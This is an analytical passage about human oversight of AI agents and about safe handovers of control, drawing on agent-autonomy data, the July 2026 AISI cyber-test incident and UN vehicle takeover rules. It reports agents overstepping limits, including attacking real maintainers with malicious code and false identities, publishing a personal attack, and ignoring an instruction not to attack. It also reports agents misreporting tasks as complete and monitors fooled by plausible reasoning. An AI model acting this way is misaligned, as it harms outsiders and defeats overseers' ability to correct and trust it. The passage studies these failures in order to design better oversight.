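Anthropic has studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts a turn from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, though this threshold then fell slightly. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a later analysis by the software vendor jellyfishresearch, put the threshold at more than an hour and found little supervision in over 80% of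 long turns.

Most turns therefore end before the user can go far. But a firm whose agents complete 100,000 turns a day would still have about a hundred very long ones each day.

Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval. New users chose automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions chose it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. The Decoder's news article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favourably, saying that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

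An interruption is weak evidence that the user was looking for harm. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also come from interactive sessions, in which the user is probably near the keyboard, so they provide little information about agents that run overnight.

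Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and some customers may have checked the work later in ways Anthropic could not see.

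Agents can also bring people back into a task by asking them questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Such a question works like a transition demand, with the advantage that the agent can usually wait for an answer. Asking helps only when the agent recognises that it should.

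### More than a person can read

Suppose Priya, a software developer, asks an agent to tidy up her company's billing program. The agent takes an action every five seconds, or 720 an hour. Priya needs 20 seconds to understand each one, so she can check only 180 an hour, even if she does nothing else. *The accountability vacuum*, an opinion article by Medsker and Virmani (2026), lists this difference in speed among the reasons nobody may be accountable for what agents do.

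Slowing the agent down would solve only part of the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an overseer must follow the agent's reasoning, plans, choice of tools and exchanges with other programs as well as its actions. These details are dense, and some disappear as the agent works, so Priya may be unable to find out why the agent changed its plan, however long she looks.

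Reading the records afterwards can be just as hard. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which the company found only after further checks began in August.

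Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed the flagged ones. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would have needed about 77 years. At this scale people have to delegate the reading to another AI system and depend on how well it does the job.

### Approval by habit

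Priya could ask the agent to stop only at important steps. Suppose it then sends her 40 approval requests a day, and one in 200 is dangerous. If she approves them all without reading them, she will make one serious mistake in a five-day week and be right the other 199 times, so she will learn to see reading them as a waste of time.

Mitchell and colleagues call the result approval fatigue. They apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents and conclude that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also review studies that link prolonged use of AI to weaker analytical thinking and less vigilance.

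Much of this evidence is early, and some of it comes from self-reports or from studies of chatbots rather than agents. It does not show how many harmful actions users approve. The higher interruption rate among experienced users suggests that they have not simply stopped paying attention. Both findings could be true, since a user might watch her task's progress closely and still overlook what the agent does to other people's files.

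Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' responses, a careless approval may teach an agent that a bad action was acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers add deliberate points of friction and design interfaces that help overseers understand the situation again when they have lost track of it. They also recommend that employers rotate overseers before they tire and help them keep up their skills.

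### Harm that builds up, and agents with several principals

Someone who reads every request carefully can still miss a harm that no single action reveals, as with the secretary agent that turned away students. The same was true when Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to suit employees' tastes, but also gave steep discounts to those who asked and repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. It had lost money by the end of the month. A single discount is normal in retail, so someone would have had to look at the accounts to see the problem.

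When Anthropic measured other companies' agents, it could examine their actions only one at a time and could not reconstruct the longer sequences they belonged to.

The vending machine also had too many people influencing it. A principal is a person or organisation that an agent acts for. The machine's principal was Anthropic, which wanted a profit, but customers could change its prices by asking. In a second trial, Anthropic used better models and added another agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved. At the *Wall Street Journal*, however, where everyone in the office had some influence over the system but nobody had overall control, it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

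This problem would be harder for agents that serve several legitimate principals, because each principal might assume that another was watching. An agent may also obey people who are not its principals. Natalie Shapira and colleagues attacked agents in a live laboratory for several weeks. Some agents complied with unauthorised requests, took destructive actions on computer systems, or reported tasks as complete when they were not, according to *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026).

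### Agents that direct other agents

If Priya's agent starts three helpers and each of these starts three more, thirteen agents are working on the billing program. At the earlier pace, they take more than 9,000 actions an hour, and she has instructed only one of them. Helpers also shorten each turn by working at the same time, so a brief run may involve a lot of work.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether such teams are as safe as a single agent that uses the same model. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested each program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal.

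The researchers asked the agents for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000, but no program could do both. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even if the program treats nobody unnecessarily. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases caught.

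Each team had a manager agent and eight coder agents. The manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder, and the coders could not message each other. The researchers compared these teams with single agents for five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

Teams that used Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, scored 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A buyer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on a different task.

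To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had another AI model read every agent's transcript. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program would harm patients, or tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. A coder responsible for one part might never run the whole program, and a coder that saw a problem might leave it alone because it was outside its assigned part. Each coder acted reasonably, since developers train agents to follow instructions closely, but no agent was looking out for the patients.

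The researchers then estimated how much of the gap this diffusion of responsibility could explain. Across the models, teams scored about 24 points lower than single agents. The gap shrank to 18 points when the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, to 17 when they added whether anyone had noticed harm, and to 4 when they added whether anyone had tried to fix it. Teams and single agents therefore differed most in what they did about a problem, although agents could not act on a problem they had never looked for.

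Some changes to the teams worked much better than others. The table shows estimated gains over the ordinary team on the sepsis task, with a single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat for the whole team | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Manager writes a safety document for everyone | 15.2 |
| One coder becomes safety lead | 26.4 |
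| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 |
| Single agent | 24.1 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having agents review each other's work. The safety document seems to have made agents more cautious within their own parts of the program, though it did not lead them to test more often. That caution may be why the document worked well alongside a lead.

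Naumov and Tao's theorems also support giving one agent authority over the outcome, but they concern a different kind of diffusion, which depends on who could have prevented an outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues instead measured how much less often agents step in to stop a harm once they have teammates.

The evidence is limited to Claude agents. The model that read the transcripts already had the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its judgements, though it had to quote evidence for them. On the news task, diffusion consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A higher safety score is not always better, since a program that treated every patient would score perfectly. The results still suggest that a team can become safer while running unattended. The safety lead is itself an agent, so appointing one may narrow a control gap without giving any person operational control.

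### Owners who are absent, hidden or dead

Priya knows that her agent exists and can return to it, but the people an agent affects sometimes cannot find whoever runs it. Anthropic describes a case in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Someone in his position can refuse the code and ask a website to remove the attack, but to stop the agent he has to find the person running it.

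The person responsible for an unattended agent may be hard to identify. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) note that an agent may be built on open-source code by contributors around the world, so that its victims cannot trace it to any one party. They also imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. They compare it to a ship whose distant owner is beyond the reach of the courts, and propose a limited legal status for such agents.

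The example of an agent that keeps running after its owner dies is hypothetical, and even that agent could be stopped because it depends on other people. The company that rents out the server could switch it off, and a bank could freeze the account that pays the rent. But neither has a reason to act until someone tells them what the agent is doing, and the owner's death removes the person most likely to notice a problem.

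### The July 2026 test

Even an expert owner can be absent at the wrong time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, regularly gives agents security challenges on simulated computer networks. In July 2026 it ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do.

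In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure its human maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

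The activity began on Saturday 25 July. AISI had no system designed to watch the runs as they happened. On Tuesday morning its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

Several of the conditions above were present together. No one was reading the 122 long runs, and part of the problem was visible only by comparing them, because one agent left public messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used. AISI had also relied on Anthropic's safety training. It had not told the agents to avoid such conduct, partly because it was unclear whether models with this kind of training needed the instruction.

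| Party | Part in the test | What it could have stopped | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Chose the task and settings, and started the runs | Any run, at any time | Ended the runs, published reports and changed its procedures |
| Anthropic | Trained Mythos 5 and let AISI test it without cyber safeguards | It could have insisted on the safeguards. | Published its own assessment |
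| GitHub, the site that hosted the project | None | The agent's accounts, once it knew about them | Helped to remove what the agent had left behind |
| The maintainer | None | The code, but not the agent | Refused the code |

AISI answered for the incident by explaining itself. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its testing by October, after it restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring. In *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's behaviour severe. Because AISI found no harm, there was little to compensate, and the case did not settle who would have been liable for any harm.

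Whether AISI deserves blame depends partly on what it should have foreseen. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI compared the incident to one that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July. That warning came only four days before AISI's incident began, but AISI had longer to consider whether an agent with internet access and no cyber safeguards should run for a weekend without live monitoring.

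### Nobody steering, or nobody able to steer

People sometimes call incidents like this a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report*, which an international group of experts writes for governments, reserves the term for worse scenarios, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

By this definition, loss of control means that nobody is steering an agent and there is no clear way for anyone to start steering it again. AISI's agents ran without a controller for up to three days, but they don't meet the definition because AISI regained control in an hour. The bank's forgotten trading program doesn't meet it either, since anyone who found the program could switch it off. An agent that nobody was steering would meet it if, for example, the agent had copied itself to machines its owners could not reach.

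Systems that people can stop but not reliably redirect fall in between. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found signs of this when they replayed the July incident in a simulation. They resumed the task from a summary of the agent's earlier work and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually acknowledged that this would harm a real person.

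The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 obeyed in 22 of 25 samples and attacked in the other three, so a principal who relied on the instruction would have been wrong 12% of the time. The instruction was in the summary, and one directly from a user might have worked better.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or less. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because it usually stated that its surroundings were fake. Anthropic's newer models almost never attacked, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had become safer.

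None of the agents in July tried to break out of its isolated environment or attack AISI's systems. Either action might have threatened AISI's ability to stop the agent. Anthropic had concluded that for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, the overall risk of significantly harmful outcomes from misaligned actions was "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

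### Is the power to stop an agent enough?

If AISI could have ended the runs at any time, perhaps it was in control all weekend. The argument would go as follows:

1. A principal who can stop an agent can prevent anything it would do next.
2. Whoever can prevent anything a system would do next controls that system.
3. So a principal who can stop an agent controls it, even when she is not watching.

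AISI was counterfactually responsible for what its agents did, because it had a strategy that was guaranteed to prevent it. An unwatched run is also not a loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*'s sense if someone has the power to stop the agent.

The first premise holds only if the principal acts in time, and she needs a reason to act. From Saturday to Tuesday, AISI had the power to end the runs but did not know that it should. If responsibility also requires knowing how to prevent the outcome, as in Naumov and Tao's straw-drawing case, it is less clear whether AISI was responsible, because it knew how to stop the agents but did not know there was anything to prevent.

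The second premise confuses being able to stop an agent with being able to direct it. If Priya halts her agent while it is moving customers' records from one database to another, she prevents its next action but may leave half of the records in each. Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done. Agents in the July test found and used accounts that another agent had left behind, and AISI and GitHub had to clear up afterwards.

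The power to stop an agent is therefore one part of operational control, and it protects others only when:

time to notice + time to stop < time until serious harm

AISI took up to three days to notice a problem with its agents, then about an hour after the alert to stop them. Stopping them twice as fast would have saved about half an hour, while live monitoring might have saved days. Most people who leave an agent running would probably also benefit more from noticing problems sooner, since they can stop the agent in a second but may take all night to realize they should.

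Live monitoring can fail if it relies on what the agent writes about its actions. Mythos 5 often stated, for bad reasons, that its real targets were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of its own similar incident, in which the company's monitor probably would not have raised an alarm because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

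## What a signal of transferred control must establish

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to take over, and the machine has to give up control at the right moment. AISI's staff could end their agents' runs, but the woman in the motorway car has to take over while it is moving at 110 km/h. If the software gives up control before she takes it, no one controls the car in the meantime.

### Letting go too early or too late

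Let *t*<sub>m</sub> be the moment when the machine releases control, and *t*<sub>h</sub> when the person gains effective control. She has effective control once she can handle whatever the machine would have handled, which usually takes longer than putting her hands on the wheel.

Suppose the machine releases control of the car at time *t*<sub>m</sub> and the human gains control at time *t*<sub>h</sub>. If she gains control after the machine releases it, nobody controls the car for *t*<sub>h</sub> − *t*<sub>m</sub> seconds. If she gains it earlier, she and the machine can both act on the car for *t*<sub>m</sub> − *t*<sub>h</sub> seconds.

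At 110 km/h, a car travels 30.6 metres every second. If the software disengaged as soon as it sounded the alarm, a driver who needed ten seconds to take over would travel about 306 metres with nobody in control. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took 25.7 seconds, enough to travel about 785 metres at that speed, though that driver was under no time pressure.

A manufacturer might program its cars to give up control ten seconds after telling the driver to take over. If one driver in a hundred needs longer than that, and the cars make 10,000 handovers a day, about a hundred of those handovers will leave a car with no one controlling it. A longer wait would reduce the number, but not to zero, because a few drivers will have fallen asleep. When the car gives up control therefore has to depend on what the driver has done, not just on how much time has passed.

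### Why a warning is not a transfer

A machine can issue a warning by itself, but it can transfer control only if several things are true of the person who receives it:

- She notices the warning. A chime does nothing if she is wearing headphones.
- She understands that she is supposed to drive, and what is happening on the road.
- She is able to drive. She may have noticed and understood everything while her seat is still tipped back.
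- She accepts the task. If a shuttle asks Maya and Tom for help, both may see the request and each may leave it to the other.

The machine must also be able to confirm these things, or it cannot determine whether handing over control is safe. Confirmation can fail at any point in the list. For example, a phone may show that a message has arrived when nobody has read it, or that someone has opened it when she has not understood it.

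### Why neither side can be certain

Computer scientists study the limits of such signals through the two generals problem. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of a valley held by an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone. Their messengers have to cross the valley, where the enemy may capture them.

The first general sends the message "attack at dawn". He cannot safely act on it, because it may not have arrived. The second general receives it and sends a confirmation, but she does not know whether the confirmation has arrived, and the first general will stay on his hill unless he receives it. If he confirms her confirmation, he does not know whether that message has arrived either.

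Sending more messages does not help. Suppose that some plan guarantees a joint attack, and choose the one that needs the fewest messages. It needs at least one, since the generals have not agreed on anything beforehand. Whoever sends the last message never learns whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message does not arrive, or the sender would sometimes attack alone. The plan would therefore work equally well without the last message. This contradicts the choice of the plan with the fewest messages, so no plan can guarantee a joint attack.

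Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses explained this result in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If *E* stands for "everyone knows that", common knowledge of a fact *p* requires every item in an infinite list:

*Ep*, *EEp*, *EEEp*, ...

Each message that arrives adds only a little to what the generals know about each other's knowledge. Halpern and Moses proved that a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge, and that messages that may be lost cannot produce it. Messages that always arrive cannot produce it either if their delivery time is uncertain.

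If exactly one party must control the car at every moment, then in a handover the machine must give up control at the instant the driver gains it. That is a joint action like the generals' attack, so no unreliable signal can guarantee it. The car's wiring may be almost perfect, but the signal must also get the attention of a driver who may be absorbed in a film, and nobody knows exactly how long that will take.

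However, the machine can ensure that at least one party is always in control by keeping control until it knows that the driver has it. This guarantees that *t*<sub>m</sub> is no earlier than *t*<sub>h</sub>, even if the driver does not know that the machine knows.

### Keeping control until someone accepts

The solution is for the party in control to keep it until confirming that the receiver has accepted and is ready. If no confirmation comes in the time available, the party in control brings the system to a safe default state. The table compares a machine that follows this rule with one that gives up control as soon as it demands a takeover.

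| What happens | Machine lets go at the demand | Machine waits for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| She never notices the demand. | Nobody is in control. | The machine keeps driving, then stops. |
| She needs longer than the designers expected. | Nobody is in control until she is ready. | The machine keeps driving, and stops if time runs out. |
| She takes over, but the machine does not register it. | She is in control. | Both act until the machine registers it. |
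| The machine mistakes a chance movement for acceptance. | Nobody is in control until she is ready. | Nobody is in control until she is ready. |

The drawback of the rule is the overlap in the third row. An overlap can be dangerous if nobody has decided whose input counts, as when both co-pilots of Air France 447 moved their sticks at once. Airbus provides a button that lets one pilot cancel the other's input, but a pilot has to press it. Overlap can also help. Drivers in George and colleagues' simulator reacted faster when they shared the steering with the automation.

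The fourth row shows that the rule is only as reliable as the confirmation. The rule also assumes that the holder can keep control. Without its airspeed readings, the autopilot of Air France 447 could not have kept control until someone accepted it.

### What pilots say to each other

Pilots who share a cockpit hand over control aloud. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airplane Flying Handbook* describes a three-step procedure. The pilot who is flying says, "You have the flight controls." The other replies, "I have the flight controls," and the first repeats, "You have the flight controls." The first pilot keeps flying until the other replies. The handbook also recommends visually checking that the other pilot has the controls.

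The second pilot's reply confirms that she has accepted control. The first pilot's repetition then confirms that he heard her, so she does not have to wonder whether he is still flying. They still lack common knowledge by Halpern and Moses's standard, but a fourth message would add little because they can see each other's hands.

When a pilot announces that he has taken the controls, he confirms who is flying but not that he understands the situation. The co-pilot who took over Air France 447 made this announcement long before he could have worked out what was wrong. He later took the controls back from his colleague without a word, which left the pilots without even the confirmation of who was flying.

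### The ten seconds in Regulation 157

A pilot can say aloud that she has taken control, but a car has to infer from its sensors whether its driver has. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires two checks on the driver, one during the drive and a stricter one when she takes over.

During the drive, the car checks whether the driver is available. She must be in the driver's seat with her belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that she could respond. Blinking and deliberate movements of the head or body both count, so she can pass while watching a film. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unfastens her belt, the car must issue a transition demand.

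At the handover, the system checks whether the driver is attentive. She must be looking mainly at the road or the mirrors, or her head movements must show that she is attending to the driving. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the system also confirms that she is attentive. This should protect a driver who grips the wheel to steady herself while she looks for her glasses.

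The protection is incomplete because the driver can override the system. If she turns the wheel with enough force for long enough, or brakes while holding it, the system must normally switch off. The regulation requires the steering threshold to vary with her attentiveness but sets no such requirement for braking. A startled driver who grabs the wheel and stamps on the brake before looking up could therefore end up in control. The system may suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision, and may delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre is over.

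If she does nothing, the software keeps driving and then stops the car. The table shows the shortest permitted sequence at 110 km/h, assuming the road ahead is clear and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal upper limit for such a stop.

| Time after the demand | Distance covered | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 metres | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, suspends the film and keeps driving |
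| 4 seconds at the latest | 122 metres | Makes the warning stronger and adds vibration or a similar physical signal |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | 306 metres | Switches on the hazard lights and begins to stop |
| 17.6 seconds | 422 metres | Comes to a standstill |

If a driver needed 25.7 seconds to take control, the car would already have been stationary for about eight seconds. She would be too late to steer it while it was moving, but it would not have been uncontrolled in the meantime.

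For an event that the system knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. In the example, that means at least 422 metres before the exit. Roadworks count as an unplanned event, and the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects them. If it first detects a closed lane 200 metres ahead, it would reach the closure in 6.5 seconds at full speed, so it can't keep its speed for the ten seconds the driver has to respond. The software has to slow or stop the car by itself, and stopping in time would take braking at about 2.3 metres per second squared.

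The sequence may take much longer if the driver has fallen asleep. She could count as available for up to 30 seconds after her last sign of activity, and the car may then warn her for another 15 seconds before it demands that she take over. Including the ten seconds after the demand, the car could travel about 1.7 kilometres before it begins to stop. The software would be driving the whole way, so the car would still have a controller during this long period without a ready driver.

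Regulation 157 is also meant to prevent confusion after the handover about which parts of the driving the car is still doing. The system must tell the driver when it switches off, and it may not switch to a lesser mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. It may, however, gradually withdraw some corrective steering while the driver gets used to the wheel.

After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or of the brakes, the car may still have no controller for a time, because no regulation can ensure that a broken car keeps control until someone accepts it. In such a failure, the car may begin its stop immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it can no longer meet the other requirements. The car need only aim to enable a safe handover.

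The checks also do not show whether the driver understands the road ahead, since she can look straight at the roadworks while thinking about her film. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, sensors can track a person's gaze, head posture and hands, but no technology can determine whether she is thinking about driving.

### The driving rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 covers only automated lane keeping and lane changes on motorways and similar roads. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for broader rules that also cover vehicles with no driver. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a news report carried by CTV News, reports that the forum adopted identical sets of rules under two international agreements whose members only partly overlap.

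The rules distinguish features that need a fallback user from features that do not. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, explains that when a feature needs a fallback user, the system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If there is no fallback user or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for a safe default state.

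Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on a manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use and its safety case, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. This approach suits a technology that varies widely between manufacturers, but it makes the safety of a handover depend more on how well an authority can judge the argument.

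To take over, a fallback user must be "suitably engaged", and one criterion is where she is looking. In papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, several governments and a road safety group proposed guidance that divides the relevant area into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the situation, she might need to have looked at one zone or several. A driver about to change lanes, for example, needs to know what is beside her as well as ahead.

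In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed further changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the changes would have these effects:

- The system would keep safe control until the handover was complete. It would reduce its own control gradually as the user took over, and increase it again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely.
- If the user was not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the system would end the handover and go to a safe default state. If she had asked to take over herself, it could simply go on driving.
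- If there was too little time for a handover in the first place, the system would go straight to a safe default state.
- The user would have to be physically in position to operate the controls, and to have responded appropriately.
- An early notice to get ready would not count as the start of the handover.

The first three proposals would write the holder's rule into the text almost word for word. The last would specify when the driver's time to take over starts, which the proposers say the existing text does not clearly define. If a manufacturer could count an early notice as the start, a driver might have used up most of her time before the system asked her to drive.

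These proposals are not yet law. The working group that will consider amendments begins its first meeting on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its final drafts.

The June rules are not yet in force either. The regulation for members of the 1958 agreement will be UN Regulation No. 185. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. CTV News reports that the agreement has 62 members, so 13 objections would stop the regulation.

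Regulation 157 followed the same timetable. According to the United Nations treaty record, members received the draft on 22 July 2020 and the regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which does not fit the notice for Regulation 185.

The parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, works differently. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency NHTSA, explains that the forum establishes such a regulation by vote. Each member country is then expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of it into national law. The June vote therefore did not by itself change what an American carmaker must do.

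### Telling people outside the car

A police officer who sees a driver watching a film, or a pedestrian trying to catch the driver's eye, may also want to know whether the car is driving itself. Japan has proposed lamps that would show when an automated system is in control. In surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70% of respondents supported making this visible from outside.

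A UN task force presented the first draft of a regulation for these lamps in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, vehicles approved under it would need the lamps at the front and rear, but for most vehicles they would be optional at the side. The European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the proposed colour, turquoise. The lamps would come on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them.

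An outsider could learn less from such a lamp than it seems. It would stay lit during the ten seconds after a transition demand, because the software would still be driving, so an outsider could not tell that a handover was under way. An unlit lamp could mean that a person was driving, or only that the car had crossed a border. The lamp also would not show whether the person in the driver's seat was ready to take over.

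Outsiders most need to know what the vehicle is about to do and whom they can contact if something is wrong. The hazard lights that Regulation 157 requires are probably more useful to the driver behind than a signal that the system is in control, because they come on as the car begins to stop. An AI agent's messages could include a contact address for someone able to stop it. Such an address could have helped the matplotlib maintainer whom an agent publicly attacked.

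### Handing work back to an AI agent's owner

An AI agent's escalation triggers are the conditions under which it should hand work back. Suppose Priya's agent is tidying customer records at two in the morning and finds that 300 customers have two billing addresses each. Her instructions require it to ask before deleting anything, so it pauses and sends her a message.

Priya can take her time, but the agent may easily misread her answer. If she taps "approve" on her phone while half asleep, she has accepted without understanding, just as a driver might grip the wheel without looking up. The agent could instead ask her to choose which address to keep and to state how many records will change. Air traffic controllers use a similar safeguard when they have pilots repeat instructions back.

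A record of the acceptance should show who accepted, what information she had at the time, what she took over and for how long. Regulation 157 requires something comparable in cars, where the system may not switch on unless the device that records its interactions with the driver is working. A log can show that the agent never gave Priya enough information to understand what she approved, though it can't show that she did understand it. Liability after a transfer is a separate legal question.

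### Authority that runs out

Like the generals' messages, a stop command may never arrive, and an owner who has died or forgotten will never send one. Time-limited authority avoids both problems because the owner's permission for the agent to act ends at a set time unless someone renews it. Computer scientists call such a permission a lease. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced the method in 1989 to coordinate computers that share files.

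A weekly lease would have stopped the bank's forgotten trading program within a week of its author's departure. With a 12-hour lease, AISI's agents could have run from Saturday to Tuesday only if someone had kept renewing it, and that person would have had several chances to check on the agents. The benefit disappears if renewal is automatic or if people renew by habit, as they do with approvals.

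Leases can also prevent two agents from acting at once, though this can leave a short gap when neither acts. Suppose one agent's permission ends at noon and another is to take over its work, but their clocks may differ by up to two seconds. If the second agent waits until its own clock shows two seconds past noon, the two will never overlap, but for up to four seconds neither will be working. This suits a database, because nobody will notice if it sits untouched for that long, while two agents that edit the same customer's account at the same time may corrupt it. The opposite choice suits a car, which may crash if it has no controller for four seconds.

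Since September 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has required highly autonomous work to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue and which side effects are acceptable, and it must include a shutdown timer or an equivalent mechanism. When the time is up, the agent must stop, then either end the work or ask for permission to continue. If the agent starts helpers, their scope may be no broader than its own.

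Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has compromised its normal chain of authority, for example by stealing the model. Even then, it should not deceive anyone, sabotage anything, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down.

This kind of passivity is a safe default when authority is in doubt, because a thief gets no work out of the model and the model does not put itself in charge. However, the model has to judge whether the evidence that control has changed hands is strong. A forged message might convince it that its real owners are impostors, which would stop legitimate work.

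Under the constitution, if an agent relays an approval that it has no authority to give itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody gave approval. Suppose Priya's agent tells one of its helpers that she has agreed to delete 300 addresses. The helper knows only that the agent sent the message, so it should check Priya's own record or ask her before doing anything irreversible.

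Both documents describe what the companies want their models to do, but models do not always comply. In the replays of the July incident, for example, Mythos 5 sometimes disobeyed an explicit instruction not to attack. A time limit is more dependable if something outside the model enforces it. If an agent's database password expires at six o'clock, the agent cannot keep working in the database by ignoring the deadline.

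### When stopping is itself dangerous

Much of this depends on having a safe state to fall back on. Whether a state is safe depends partly on how soon someone can take over:

time until serious harm in the default state > time until someone takes control

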